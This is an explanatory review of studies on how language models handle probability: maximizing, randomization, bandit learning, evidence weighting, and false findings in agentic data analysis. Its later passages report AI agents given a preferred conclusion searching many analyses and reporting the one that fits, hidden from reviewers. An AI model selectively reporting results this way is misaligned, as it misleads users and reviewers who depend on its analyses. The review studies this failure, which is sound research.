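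A control experiment with four of the models tested this explanation. The larger group now had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, against 9 and 4 in the smaller group. With a uniform prior, the estimated probability of a good act is higher for the smaller group (0.667 against 0.654), yet the models chose that group only 22 to 35% of the time. Maximizing with a uniform prior can't explain this result, but a slightly stronger prior can. If the observer adds three imaginary acts of each kind to each record, instead of one, the estimates become 0.633 for the larger group and 0.632 for the smaller.

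Better evidence against maximizing comes from a control in which both groups had 13 statements, with 9 good acts in one group and 7 in the other. The add-one estimates are 0.667 and 0.533, a gap of 13 percentage points. The four models chose the better group 61 to 80% of the time. In the original task, where the gap is only one point, the same models chose the larger group 68 to 95% of the time. GPT-4o went from 70% with the wide gap to 95% with the narrow one. For two of the models the difference was within sampling error, but a model that chose by the higher estimate should have been more consistent when the gap was wide. The number of statements itself seems to have influenced the models' choices.

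Mai and colleagues also told three open models to consider only the proportion of positive statements and ignore the totals. Under that instruction the groups are tied, so an unbiased model should choose each one half the time. A distilled DeepSeek model did choose the smaller group half the time, but Llama and Gemma models still chose it only about a quarter of the time. The Llama and Gemma models may have miscounted, since some statements are hard to classify, such as one about a deer that stayed neutral in a quarrel.

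In the third task, people and models rated how strongly two events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain". In one story, the owners of three competing construction companies stay at the same guesthouse, and all three companies then raise their prices sharply. Over two such stories, people's ratings averaged 4.3 and the models' averaged 5.4. Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as a sign of illusory pattern perception. But the owners' stay at the same guesthouse is real evidence of a connection, because it is more likely if they fixed prices than if they didn't.

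The four models in the control experiment also responded to the strength of the evidence. Their average ratings fell to about 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 when records confirmed one. GPT-5.2's rating of 6.2 for the original stories looks high, but those stories have no known answer to compare it with.

The three tasks show that models can treat the amount of evidence as a sign of quality, and that they connect suggestive events more readily than people do. None of the tasks contains a random sequence, so they don't measure how often a model would find a pattern in a list of coin flips.

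### Real rules that models miss

A model could avoid false alarms by never reporting a pattern, but it would then miss every real one. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize real rules in games of rock-paper-scissors. Some players chose each move independently with fixed probabilities. Others were Markov players, whose move depended only on the opponent's previous move, such as one who always copied it. Each model read 100 to 1,000 rounds of a game and had to identify both players from a list of 19 strategies.

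The games contained more than enough evidence to identify each player's strategy. A copying player always repeats the opponent's last move, while a player who chooses evenly at random repeats it a third of the time. Each matching round therefore triples the odds that the player is copying rather than choosing at random. Five such rounds are enough to overcome a prior of one in a hundred, and ten multiply the odds by 59,049. A simple program identified every player correctly at every length by calculating how probable the record was under each strategy.

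The seven language models did much worse. On average, all of them identified Markov players less often than the other players, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5. Copiers can't be identified by counting moves, because a player who copies an opponent who prefers rock will also play rock most often.

All seven models got worse at identifying players with fixed probabilities as the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, and nearly all got worse at identifying Markov players. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87% to 66% on players with fixed probabilities and from 70% to 42% on Markov players.

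DeepSeek Reasoner identified Markov players less accurately after seeing more rounds, although more evidence should help an observer miss fewer rules and report fewer false ones. It detected 82% of the Markov players after 100 rounds and 78% after 1,000. All of its Markov identifications were correct after 100 rounds, but only 68% were correct after 1,000. In the rest, the player followed a different rule or didn't react to the opponent at all. DeepSeek Chat, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, detected only 14% of the Markov players after 1,000 rounds, and about nine in ten of its Markov identifications were wrong.

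These results seem to conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, whose language models predicted hidden Markov sequences better as they saw more observations, but the two studies used different tasks. Dai and colleagues measured predictions of the next observation, while Wang and colleagues asked models to name a strategy, which requires comparing hundreds of rounds. A model's next-token probabilities might reflect a rule that the model fails to name.

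The layout of the record also affected which rules the models found. When the researchers presented 100 rounds as a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on Markov players fell from 58% to 29%, while its accuracy on the other players rose from 72% to 98%. For GPT-4.1 with 1,000 rounds, the table had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on Markov players from 42% to 56% and lowering it on the others from 66% to 54%. A count of false alarms from a single format can therefore understate or overstate a model's general tendency to report patterns that aren't there.

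A model could recognize a rule and still fail to apply it. In a separate test, the models received the true history of a game and had to give a Markov player's next move, which the player's rule fully determined. DeepSeek Reasoner was right 93% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat were right only a little more than half the time. Even for players it had identified correctly, GPT-5-mini gave the right move only 70% of the time.

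Wang and colleagues also asked models to continue sequences generated from three symbols by Markov chains of order 1, 2, 4 and 8. Up to order 4, the continuations usually followed the chain better than symbol frequencies alone would explain. At order 8, this advantage shrank sharply for most models and disappeared for some, partly because the models had too little data. A chain of order 8 with three symbols has 6,561 contexts, and the longest sequences had 2,048 symbols, so most contexts never appeared. Still, a program that used shorter contexts when necessary came closer to the true probabilities than any of the language models. Stating every transition probability in the prompt removed the need to learn the rule from the sequence, but it did not reliably help the models.

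## When they must choose, do language models maximize?

When a model has to pick heads or tails, we can compare its answers with those of people in the guessing game. A model that picks the likelier side every time scores as well as a maximizer, but it may pick that side because the question lists it first, because it was correct early on, or because it was the most recent outcome. Experiments that vary the order of the options, the labels or the odds can distinguish these habits from maximizing.

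### The 70/30 task

In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips, 70 on one side and 30 on the other, and asked it to predict either the next flip or the next ten. Half the prompts gave only the totals, and half listed every flip. A parallel version used black and white balls drawn from a bag. Zaroukian ran each of the 16 prompts in 20 fresh chats in November 2024, producing 320 replies.

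When asked for one prediction, the model overwhelmingly named the more frequent outcome. Sampling its answers at 70% would have produced that outcome in only about 14 of every 20 chats. The list with mostly heads ended in tails, so the model was not just repeating the last flip.

When asked for ten predictions, the model named the more frequent outcome 81% of the time for the coin and 84% for the balls. At 81%, it would get 62% of its coin predictions right on average, compared with 58% for matching and 70% for maximizing. But the prompt contained no mention of a score, and a request for ten flips can sound like a request for a realistic series. The lower rate may therefore come from a different reading of the task rather than a worse strategy.

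GPT-4o mini also counted badly. When it saw the full list, it usually summarized the list first, and in one case it reported 62 black balls and 48 white ones out of 100. Such an error doesn't harm a single prediction as long as the more common color still gets the higher count.

A later test stated the odds and the reward. The survey dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) includes a problem about a deck with seven cards marked "1" and three marked "2". Someone shuffles the deck ten times, and the respondent predicts the top card each time for an imaginary $100 per correct answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave the problem to models standing in for real people. Qwen 2.5 Max maximized every time, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 99.6%. A model that imitated people well would have matched some of the time.

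*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a betting game. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet part of their points on the colour of the box that hid a coin. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose the more common colour nearly every time, whether the split was 6:4 or 9:1. The 120 human players chose it less reliably, especially at 6:4.

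The models' bets changed little with the odds, so they don't show whether the models distinguished a 60% chance from a 90% one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points at every split, while people bet about a quarter at 6:4 and more as the odds improved. Constant high bets fit the aim of getting the highest average score, because even at 6:4 a bet gains a fifth of its size on average. That aim can't explain GPT-4o's bets, which were also fairly constant but usually below half of its points.

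### Following the last outcome

Models have more trouble when they must learn the odds over many rounds. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky had 110 people and two models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash) play 100-round games with two options. Players did not know the payoffs in advance, but they saw the results of both options after each choice, so they never had to pick an option just to learn about it. The models saw earlier rounds either as part of an ongoing conversation or as a full history repeated in every prompt.

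The table shows how often players chose option B in the four games. The "last outcome" column gives the rate for a player who always picks the option that paid more in the previous round and breaks ties at random.

| Option A pays | Option B pays | Better on average | Last outcome | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 90% | 74–90% | 71% |
| 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | B | 10% | 14–49% | 28% |
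| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, in the same rounds as A | B | 75% | 59–96% | 91% |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, in the rounds when A pays 0 | B | 50% | 50–61% | 65% |

The models' averages are similar to people's. Both took the bad gamble in the top row and mostly avoided the good one in the next, as if rare outcomes hardly mattered. Both also chose the better option more often when it never paid less than the other. But a player who always chose whichever option did better in the previous round would have much the same averages. That player would take the bad gamble in 90% of rounds because it gives the better result 90% of the time.

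On average, the models' choices agreed with this rule in 78 to 91% of rounds, depending on the model and format, and people's agreed in 67%. Even 67% overstates how much people relied on the last outcome. In the game with the bad gamble, someone who took it 71% of the time, regardless of earlier outcomes, would agree with the rule in 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 67% of rounds, the same rate as people.

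The game in the bottom row is a cleaner test, because a player who ignores order agrees with the rule half the time whatever their preference. People agreed with it 58% of the time and the models 87 to 100%. Following the rule in this game earns an average of 3.75 points per round, less than the 4.5 from always choosing B.

Models and people also reacted differently to rare events. After the gamble lost 10 points, the models avoided it in the next round and were nearly back to their usual rate one round later. People showed the wavy recency effect, choosing the gamble most often three rounds after the loss. A surprise also made people change course, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they had just played safe, 58% took the gamble in the next round after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win, a pattern none of the models showed.

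In the conversation format, GPT-4o mini alternated between the safe option and the good gamble almost every round. It therefore took the gamble in 49% of rounds, about as often as an indifferent player would. Its choices fitted win-stay, lose-shift 92% of the time, which in this game means switching after any round that scores zero or less. The safe option always gave zero points and the gamble usually lost one, so following this rule meant switching after almost every round.

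Horowitz and Plonsky found that changing the temperature between 0.2 and 2 had very little effect. Giving the models the full history helped only a little, although it contained enough information to calculate each option's average payoff. Gemini with the full history did best and slowly learned to favour B in the two bottom games. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

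Predicting that a biased coin will repeat its last outcome would look like matching, but it takes much less effort than looking for patterns. Horowitz and Plonsky suspect that people's odder reactions come from a search for patterns, and that people would therefore do better than models where a pattern exists, but they did not test this. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) offers some support from a two-option game whose rewards reversed in a regular two-step pattern. Every model tested missed the pattern and kept making the same mistakes through all 20 blocks.

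### Told to choose with a given probability

Always picking the more likely option is a mistake when the prompt tells the model to choose at random with stated probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested rate was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. At 49%, it answered "0" nearly every time. In all eight models, the rate of "1" answers jumped from near zero to near 100% around a requested rate of 50%.

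Low temperature can't explain such a sharp jump. If a model gave "1" a probability of 0.49, the temperature would have to be below 0.01 before "1" appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. Yang and Zhang also raised Gemini's temperature to the maximum of 2, which had essentially no effect. Gemini must have assigned almost all the probability to one answer before sampling.

When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, the second tended to offset the first. At a requested rate of 49%, the first answer was still "0", but the second was almost always "1". With ten answers per reply, the overall rate came closer to the target, but the number of "1"s varied too little from reply to reply. At a requested rate of 15%, ten independent draws would give exactly one "1" in 35% of replies and three or more in 18%. Most models gave exactly one far more often than that, while Qwen 3 gave none in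 98.8% of replies.

Some models worked out the right probability but didn't use it. In one prompt, a fragment of genetic material fitted two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments had matched gene A while 1,500 had matched gene B. The instructions were to make the final totals reflect the genes' true activity. All five models given this problem concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, then almost always answered B. Over many fragments, this would make gene B look far more active than it is.

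Foster's late-2026 experiment confirms this with newer models and nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the likelier letter in all 960 replies, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six. A model that always chose the likelier letter would miss the target by 15.4 percentage points on average, even if it split its choices evenly at 50%. Gemini's average error was 15.5 points, so nearly all of it came from maximizing.

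The models did not choose randomly even when shown their earlier choices. At a requested rate of 50%, most of them alternated. At one third, Gemma 4 filled a quota, choosing the named letter exactly three times in ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. The three commercial models still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with probability one third, a model can ask for a number and choose that letter if the number is below one third. The models used the tool in nearly every decision, and their errors fell sharply:

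| Model | Average error without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Chance alone would produce an error of about 2.5 points for the top three models and 1.3 points for the others, which gave more replies. The models therefore understood the instruction well enough to follow it, but could not produce the randomness themselves.

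A tool helps only if the model uses it. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins more when the two choices match and the other wins more when they differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Raising the first player's prize for one option should not change how often that player picks it, because the player's equilibrium mix of choices depends on the opponent's prizes. But without the tool, models that reasoned before answering chose the option with the largest prize 95 to 99.7% of the time, and people in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time.

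The models often gave the correct mix in their reasoning. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, "But since I have to pick one", and took the larger prize. When the tool was available, Gemma used it in 98% of decisions with equal prizes but only 7% with unequal ones. An opponent who had seen a sample of past choices could still have earned 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models.

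### Preferences for a label or a position

When two options are equally likely, language models often choose based on their order or wording. Yang and Zhang told models to choose between two words, each with a 50% probability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". But when they lowered the favoured word's probability to 49%, Gemini never chose it, even when it came first.

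Some models' choices depend on the order in which the options are given. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose the letter named first in the instruction 56% of the time, even when that letter's stated probability was 1%. In *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, GPT-5.2 always chose the likelier option, while GPT-4.1-mini always chose the one listed first. GPT-4.1-mini would also have looked like a maximizer if the likelier option had always been listed first.

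In matching pennies with equal prizes, Gemma split its choices evenly between the options only because Foster shuffled their order. As the player who wants to match, it reasoned and then chose whichever option was listed first in all 1,440 replies.

### Early wins and fixed choices

In many games, unlike the guessing game, players see only the payoff of the option they chose, so a player who never tries the other option can't find out whether it is better. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on such a game. In each game, the model made 100 visits to planets X and Y, looking for gold. Each model played 200 games in each condition.

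When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models' choices split roughly evenly on average, as people's did. But in 90 to 97% of individual games at temperature 0, the model made at least 80% of its trips to one planet. People's share of visits to a planet typically varied by 18 percentage points from person to person, while the models' shares varied by as much as 45 points from game to game. The largest possible figure is 50 points, which would occur if a model visited only X in half of the games and only Y in the other half.

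The models almost always started with X, the planet that the prompt named first. An early win there can make a simple learner choose X for the rest of the game. Suppose the learner starts by valuing both planets at zero and always visits the one with the higher value. After each visit, it moves that planet's value a fifth of the way towards 1 if it won, or towards 0 if it lost. One win on X raises X's value to 0.2. Later losses reduce it to 0.16, then 0.13, then 0.10, but never to zero, which is still Y's value, so the learner keeps choosing X.

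The researchers fitted a learner of this kind and concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. The explanation of how they choose seems incomplete. The researchers capped the parameter for how strictly choices follow values at 5, and the fits reached that cap. Even at 5, with a win counted as 1, the learner would choose a planet valued at 0.25 over one valued at zero only 78% of the time. At temperature 0, the models stayed with the same planet after 91 to 97% of losses. Something else must have added to their persistence, perhaps a tendency to repeat the last answer.

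Staying with the first planet they tried didn't lower the models' scores in this game, because both planets were equally good. It didn't lower them in the other condition either, where the models tried X first and X gave a reward 75% of the time, compared with 25% for Y. At temperature 0 the models chose X on 95 to 98% of trips, which is close to maximizing, but a player who never left X would have scored 75 on average without learning anything. A version with the better planet in second place would show whether the models had learned which planet was better or were just repeating their first choice.

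Higher temperatures weakened the habit but did not remove it. When the planets were equally good, DeepSeek at temperature 2 still returned to the same planet after 85% of losses. When one planet was better, Gemini's share of visits to it fell to 65% at that temperature, so the extra randomness worsened its performance.

### When the better option changes

Reversing the odds distinguishes a maximizer from a stubborn player. The same three researchers, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), ran such a test in April 2026 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. They told the models that the better planet might change several times. Over 250 rounds, the chances of a win moved between 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. The odds changed after the player had mostly chosen the right planet for a while, or after 16 rounds if they had not. One schedule went through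 the three sets of odds in a fixed cycle, and the other picked the next set at random.

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
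| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People, from an earlier study | – | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed after more than 93% of wins but switched much less often than people did after losses. Staying after a single loss is often right, though the researchers treat the models' low switching rate as a weakness. Suppose a player is 95% sure that its planet is the one that wins 80% of the time rather than the one that wins 20%. A loss is four times as likely on the bad planet, so one loss lowers this confidence to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%. The player should leave only after the third loss in a row. On the random schedule, Gemini switched after losses less than half as often as people did but won about as often.

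DeepSeek's result can't be defended in this way. It won only 84 rounds on the fixed schedule, while guessing at random would win 125, because the two planets' chances always average 50%. This is partly because the game moved on quickly when a player chose well and slowly when they chose badly, so anyone who kept choosing the same planet spent more time on the wrong one. In the learner fitted to DeepSeek's choices, wins changed the value it placed on a planet, but losses barely did.

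The models stuck with the old favourite longer on the random schedule, yet won more. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest that the models become more committed when the schedule is unpredictable. But the schedules also differed in how often staying was a mistake. The fixed cycle always passed through a 50/50 period between 80/20 and 20/80, so the better planet was different after each complete change. On the random schedule, the 80/20 state could return after a 50/50 period, and the old favourite was then best again in a quarter of cases. Staying with it was then correct, but the researchers' definition still counts it as persistence. This may explain some of the longer persistence and extra wins.

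Renaming the planets and reversing their order in control runs changed little, so the labels do not explain the persistence here. A temperature of zero does not explain it either, because all the models ran at temperature 1.

### What reasoning changes

Models that write out their reasoning before answering usually come closer to maximizing than other models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) offered 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The paper compared each set of choices with those of a player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

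Among the leading commercial and open models, the reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while the conversational models' correlations stayed below 0.5. People's correlation was only 0.14, but gambles of this kind are known to draw people away from the higher average. The order of the two gambles strongly affected most of the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Every commercial model maximized less when given past payoffs instead of stated odds, and the drop was much larger for the conversational models.

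Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to training in mathematics. For example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the comparison used three pairs of gambles, and the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

Reasoning has the opposite effect when models are asked to choose at random. In Foster's experiment, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 replies without reasoning and in 46 with it. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

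Reasoning also helps models use evidence better, but it helps less with how they collect it. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), players had to find the biased button among four. It gave red 90% of the time, and the others gave red 50% of the time. A player could press between 2 and 15 times, with some buttons blocked in each round, before naming the biased one. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.2, so one green nearly cancels three reds.

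People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models that reasoned did better in longer games, but the others did about as well after a few presses as after many, so they made little use of the extra evidence. Reasoning improved the models' final choices far more than their choices of which buttons to press. The best quarter of the human players chose their presses better than any model.

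A similar limit appears in games with drifting rewards. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily players try options they know little about. Reasoning raised this tendency in models to human levels in a game with two options whose average rewards stayed fixed for ten rounds. It also raised the tendency in a game with four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, but models still explored less effectively than people.

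## How far can a model's inference from a small sample be trusted?

Suppose a gardener tries a new seed treatment on ten pairs of plants, each with one treated and one untreated plant. The treated plant grows taller in seven pairs. The gardener types the results into a chatbot and asks whether the treatment works.

The add-one rule gives the next pair a 0.67 chance of success. Under the uniform prior behind that rule, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.39 and 0.89. That interval includes 0.5, the rate for a treatment that does nothing. A useless treatment would do at least this well 17% of the time, because 176 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten fair flips contain seven or more heads.

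Seven successes in ten slightly favors a useless treatment over one whose success rate could be anything. A fair coin gives seven heads in ten flips 11.7% of the time. If the coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, each count from 0 to 10 has the same 1 in 11 chance, so seven heads comes up 9.1% of the time. If the gardener thought beforehand that 80% of such treatments do nothing, the result should raise the probability that this one does nothing to 84%. The chance of success with the next pair would then be about 53%.

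### What a model's habits add to the error

The order of the ten results should make no difference, but it does to a model that discounts old evidence. The table applies the forgetting estimator from the coin experiments to the gardener's results, with the three failures either first or last:

| Forgetting factor γ | Failures first | Failures last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (add-one rule) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
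| 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 0.47 | above 0.99 | 0.10 |

At 0.97, the error is small compared with the uncertainty that comes from having only ten results. At 0.47, the answer depends almost entirely on the last few pairs, but that value comes from a small chat model and a coin whose bias changed halfway, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

A confident answer causes a different problem, because the gardener may take it to mean that the success rate is high. Under the uniform prior, there is an 89% chance that the rate is above one half, so "Yes, it works" is the better bet if the gardener has to choose between yes and no. But the larger models that Samanta and colleagues tested often gave next-flip probabilities near 0 or 1, and someone who took 0.95 as an estimate of the success rate would make bad plans. If the treatment needs a success rate of at least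 80% to pay for itself, the chance that its rate is that high is only 16%.

The model may also explain the three failures. Suppose five of the pairs stood on the upper shelf and five on the lower, and all three failures were on the lower shelf. The shelf may not be the cause, because three failures placed at random all fall in the same half of the pairs one time in six. With ten unrelated ways to split the pairs in half, such as by shelf, watering day or pot colour, at least one will put all three failures in the same half 84% of the time. Such an explanation may persuade the gardener to leave out the lower shelf and report five successes in five pairs, which would raise the estimate from 0.67 to 0.86.

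### When seven in ten is the best of many

The calculation changes again if the gardener tried twenty treatments, each on ten pairs, and asks only about one that did well. If none of the twenty has any effect, the chances of seeing a good result are:

| Successes in ten | In one treatment | At least once in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17% | 98% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 68% |
| 9 or more | 1% | 19% |
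| 10 | 0.1% | 2% |

Among twenty useless treatments, a result of seven out of ten is almost certain, and only a perfect ten would be surprising. If the prompt includes only the best treatment's result, the model cannot account for the other nineteen. It can follow Bayes' rule exactly, report 0.67, and still mislead the gardener.

### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

An estimate also needs to change by the right amount when more results arrive. Suppose the gardener tests the original treatment on sixteen more pairs and gets four successes. The total is then 11 successes in 26 pairs, and the add-one rule gives 12/28, or 0.43. A model that counted the first ten pairs as 64 would give 0.61, and one that counted them as two would give 0.32. Before the new results, all three estimates would have been between 0.60 and 0.69.

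Li and colleagues, in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this property, which they call weight: the number of new observations that a current estimate is worth. They gave models old evidence with a share π of heads, followed by m new flips with a share κ of heads, and varied both shares. They then fitted the model's estimate after the new flips, p, with the equation

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here c is a constant, a measures how much the estimate still depends on the old evidence, and S measures how much it depends on the new. The weight w is

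w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with a uniform prior who has seen 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16, or 64. Dividing a by S also keeps w the same for a model that understates every difference by the same factor. For example, a model that moves half as far as it should in response to both old and new evidence still gets a weight of 64.

The study covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The old evidence was either a written record of the flips or a summary that stated the number of heads and tails. Each model then answered one of two questions, how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would give 64 flips a weight of 64 in every column of this table, which shows five of the nine models:

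| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 observations the weight of 20 to 53 observations when they were presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models did not weight them more accurately. The weights differed from 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, and by 2.5 in the three largest.

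Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the proportion from the summary in 74% of its answers, without adjusting for the new flips. Many of its other answers did adjust for them. So a single estimate may move much more or much less than the average weight suggests.

Li and colleagues also tested samples of eight, close to the size of the gardener's. In the six models they ran on their own machines, eight observations had the weight of between 0 and 21 observations when presented as a record, and between 4 and 71 when presented as a summary. In its expected count for the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B gave a summary of eight flips about as much weight as a summary of 64, so it seems to have used the proportion and mostly ignored the sample size.

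A line break could change how strongly a model responded to new flips. When sixteen new flips began a new line after a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's next-flip probability responded to them almost twice as strongly as an ideal observer's would, but it did not respond at all when the same flips continued the old line.

### Why the weight goes missing, and what restores it

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running total of their evidence and instead estimate the bias from the text each time they answer. To test this, they let Llama-3.1-8B process a full record of 64 flips, then blocked later positions from attending to the first 48. The estimate's dependence on the record fell to 34% of its earlier level, and its weight fell to 29%. The model still relied on attending to flips it had already processed. This fits the proposal, but it doesn't rule out a separate store of weight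 that the blocking also disrupted.

In another test, the researchers changed the models' internal activity directly, so that the next-flip probability matched what a record with more heads or more tails would produce. After sixteen new flips, two 8-billion-parameter models kept at most 12% and 24% of this change, but both kept over 40% of the difference that real records made. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept the artificial change at least as well as the effect of a real record. Most of its layers use a running memory instead of attending to earlier text, so the explanation may depend on a model's design.

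Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering, 64 observations in either form counted as 58 to 67, and a sample of 16 counted as 15 or 16. The models usually wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total, which weights every observation equally.

But the answers matched the models' written counts even when the counts were wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's miscounts would have changed the answer in 183 cases, and in 179 of them the model gave the answer that fitted its own count. After new flips, the three models gave the answer that fitted the true counts in 64 to 79% of cases when they had to count a record of 64 flips, and in 94 to 99% when they were given a summary.

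Recent commercial models did better without visible work. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave them a weight of 67 to 72 as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66 in both forms, but users can't switch its reasoning off. The large errors in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a user of a leading model will see on a list of coin flips. With real data, the model often also chooses how to analyse them, which adds a further difficulty.

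### What models find in data without an effect

If a dataset contains no real effect, any effect a model reports is false. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built experiments from real databases, such as records of customer reviews, and assigned a pretend treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments. In each experiment, a model had ten rounds to change which variables it adjusted for, and saw the estimated effect and its 95% interval every time. It then chose which analysis to report.

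A 95% interval should exclude the true effect 5% of the time. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, gave intervals that excluded the true effect of zero in 7.5% of experiments. The intervals they reported did so in 11.1%, so searching explains only part of the excess over 5%.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding 40% of the time. The rate here is much lower because the ten analyses used the same outcomes and differed only in their adjustments, so they mostly agreed. Analyzing one dataset in ten similar ways is less likely to produce a false finding than testing ten treatments and reporting the best.

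A model can mislead more when it has more freedom in its analysis and a preferred answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents analysed whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Their prompts described some as favouring immigration and others as opposing it, but instructed all of them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the real data, the two groups' average estimates of the change in welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the groups still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points.

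In the real data for this question and three others, the two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents saw how each choice changed the estimate. The final selection widened the gap. Little of this showed in the finished reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and at least two of three human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they checked. A review can confirm that the reported analysis is correct, but it can't reveal the others that were tried.

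An agent's written verdict can also change when its estimates barely change. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. With this prompt, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as hypothesized, rose only from 19% to 26%, but its overall verdict flipped.

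### Pure noise and underpowered studies

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave the coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, such as whether better-looking teachers get higher ratings. The agent answered on a scale from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. The researchers also made a pure-noise version of each dataset by shuffling every column separately, which breaks all the links between variables. They ran the agent 100 times on each version, noise and original, with small changes to the wording or the column names.

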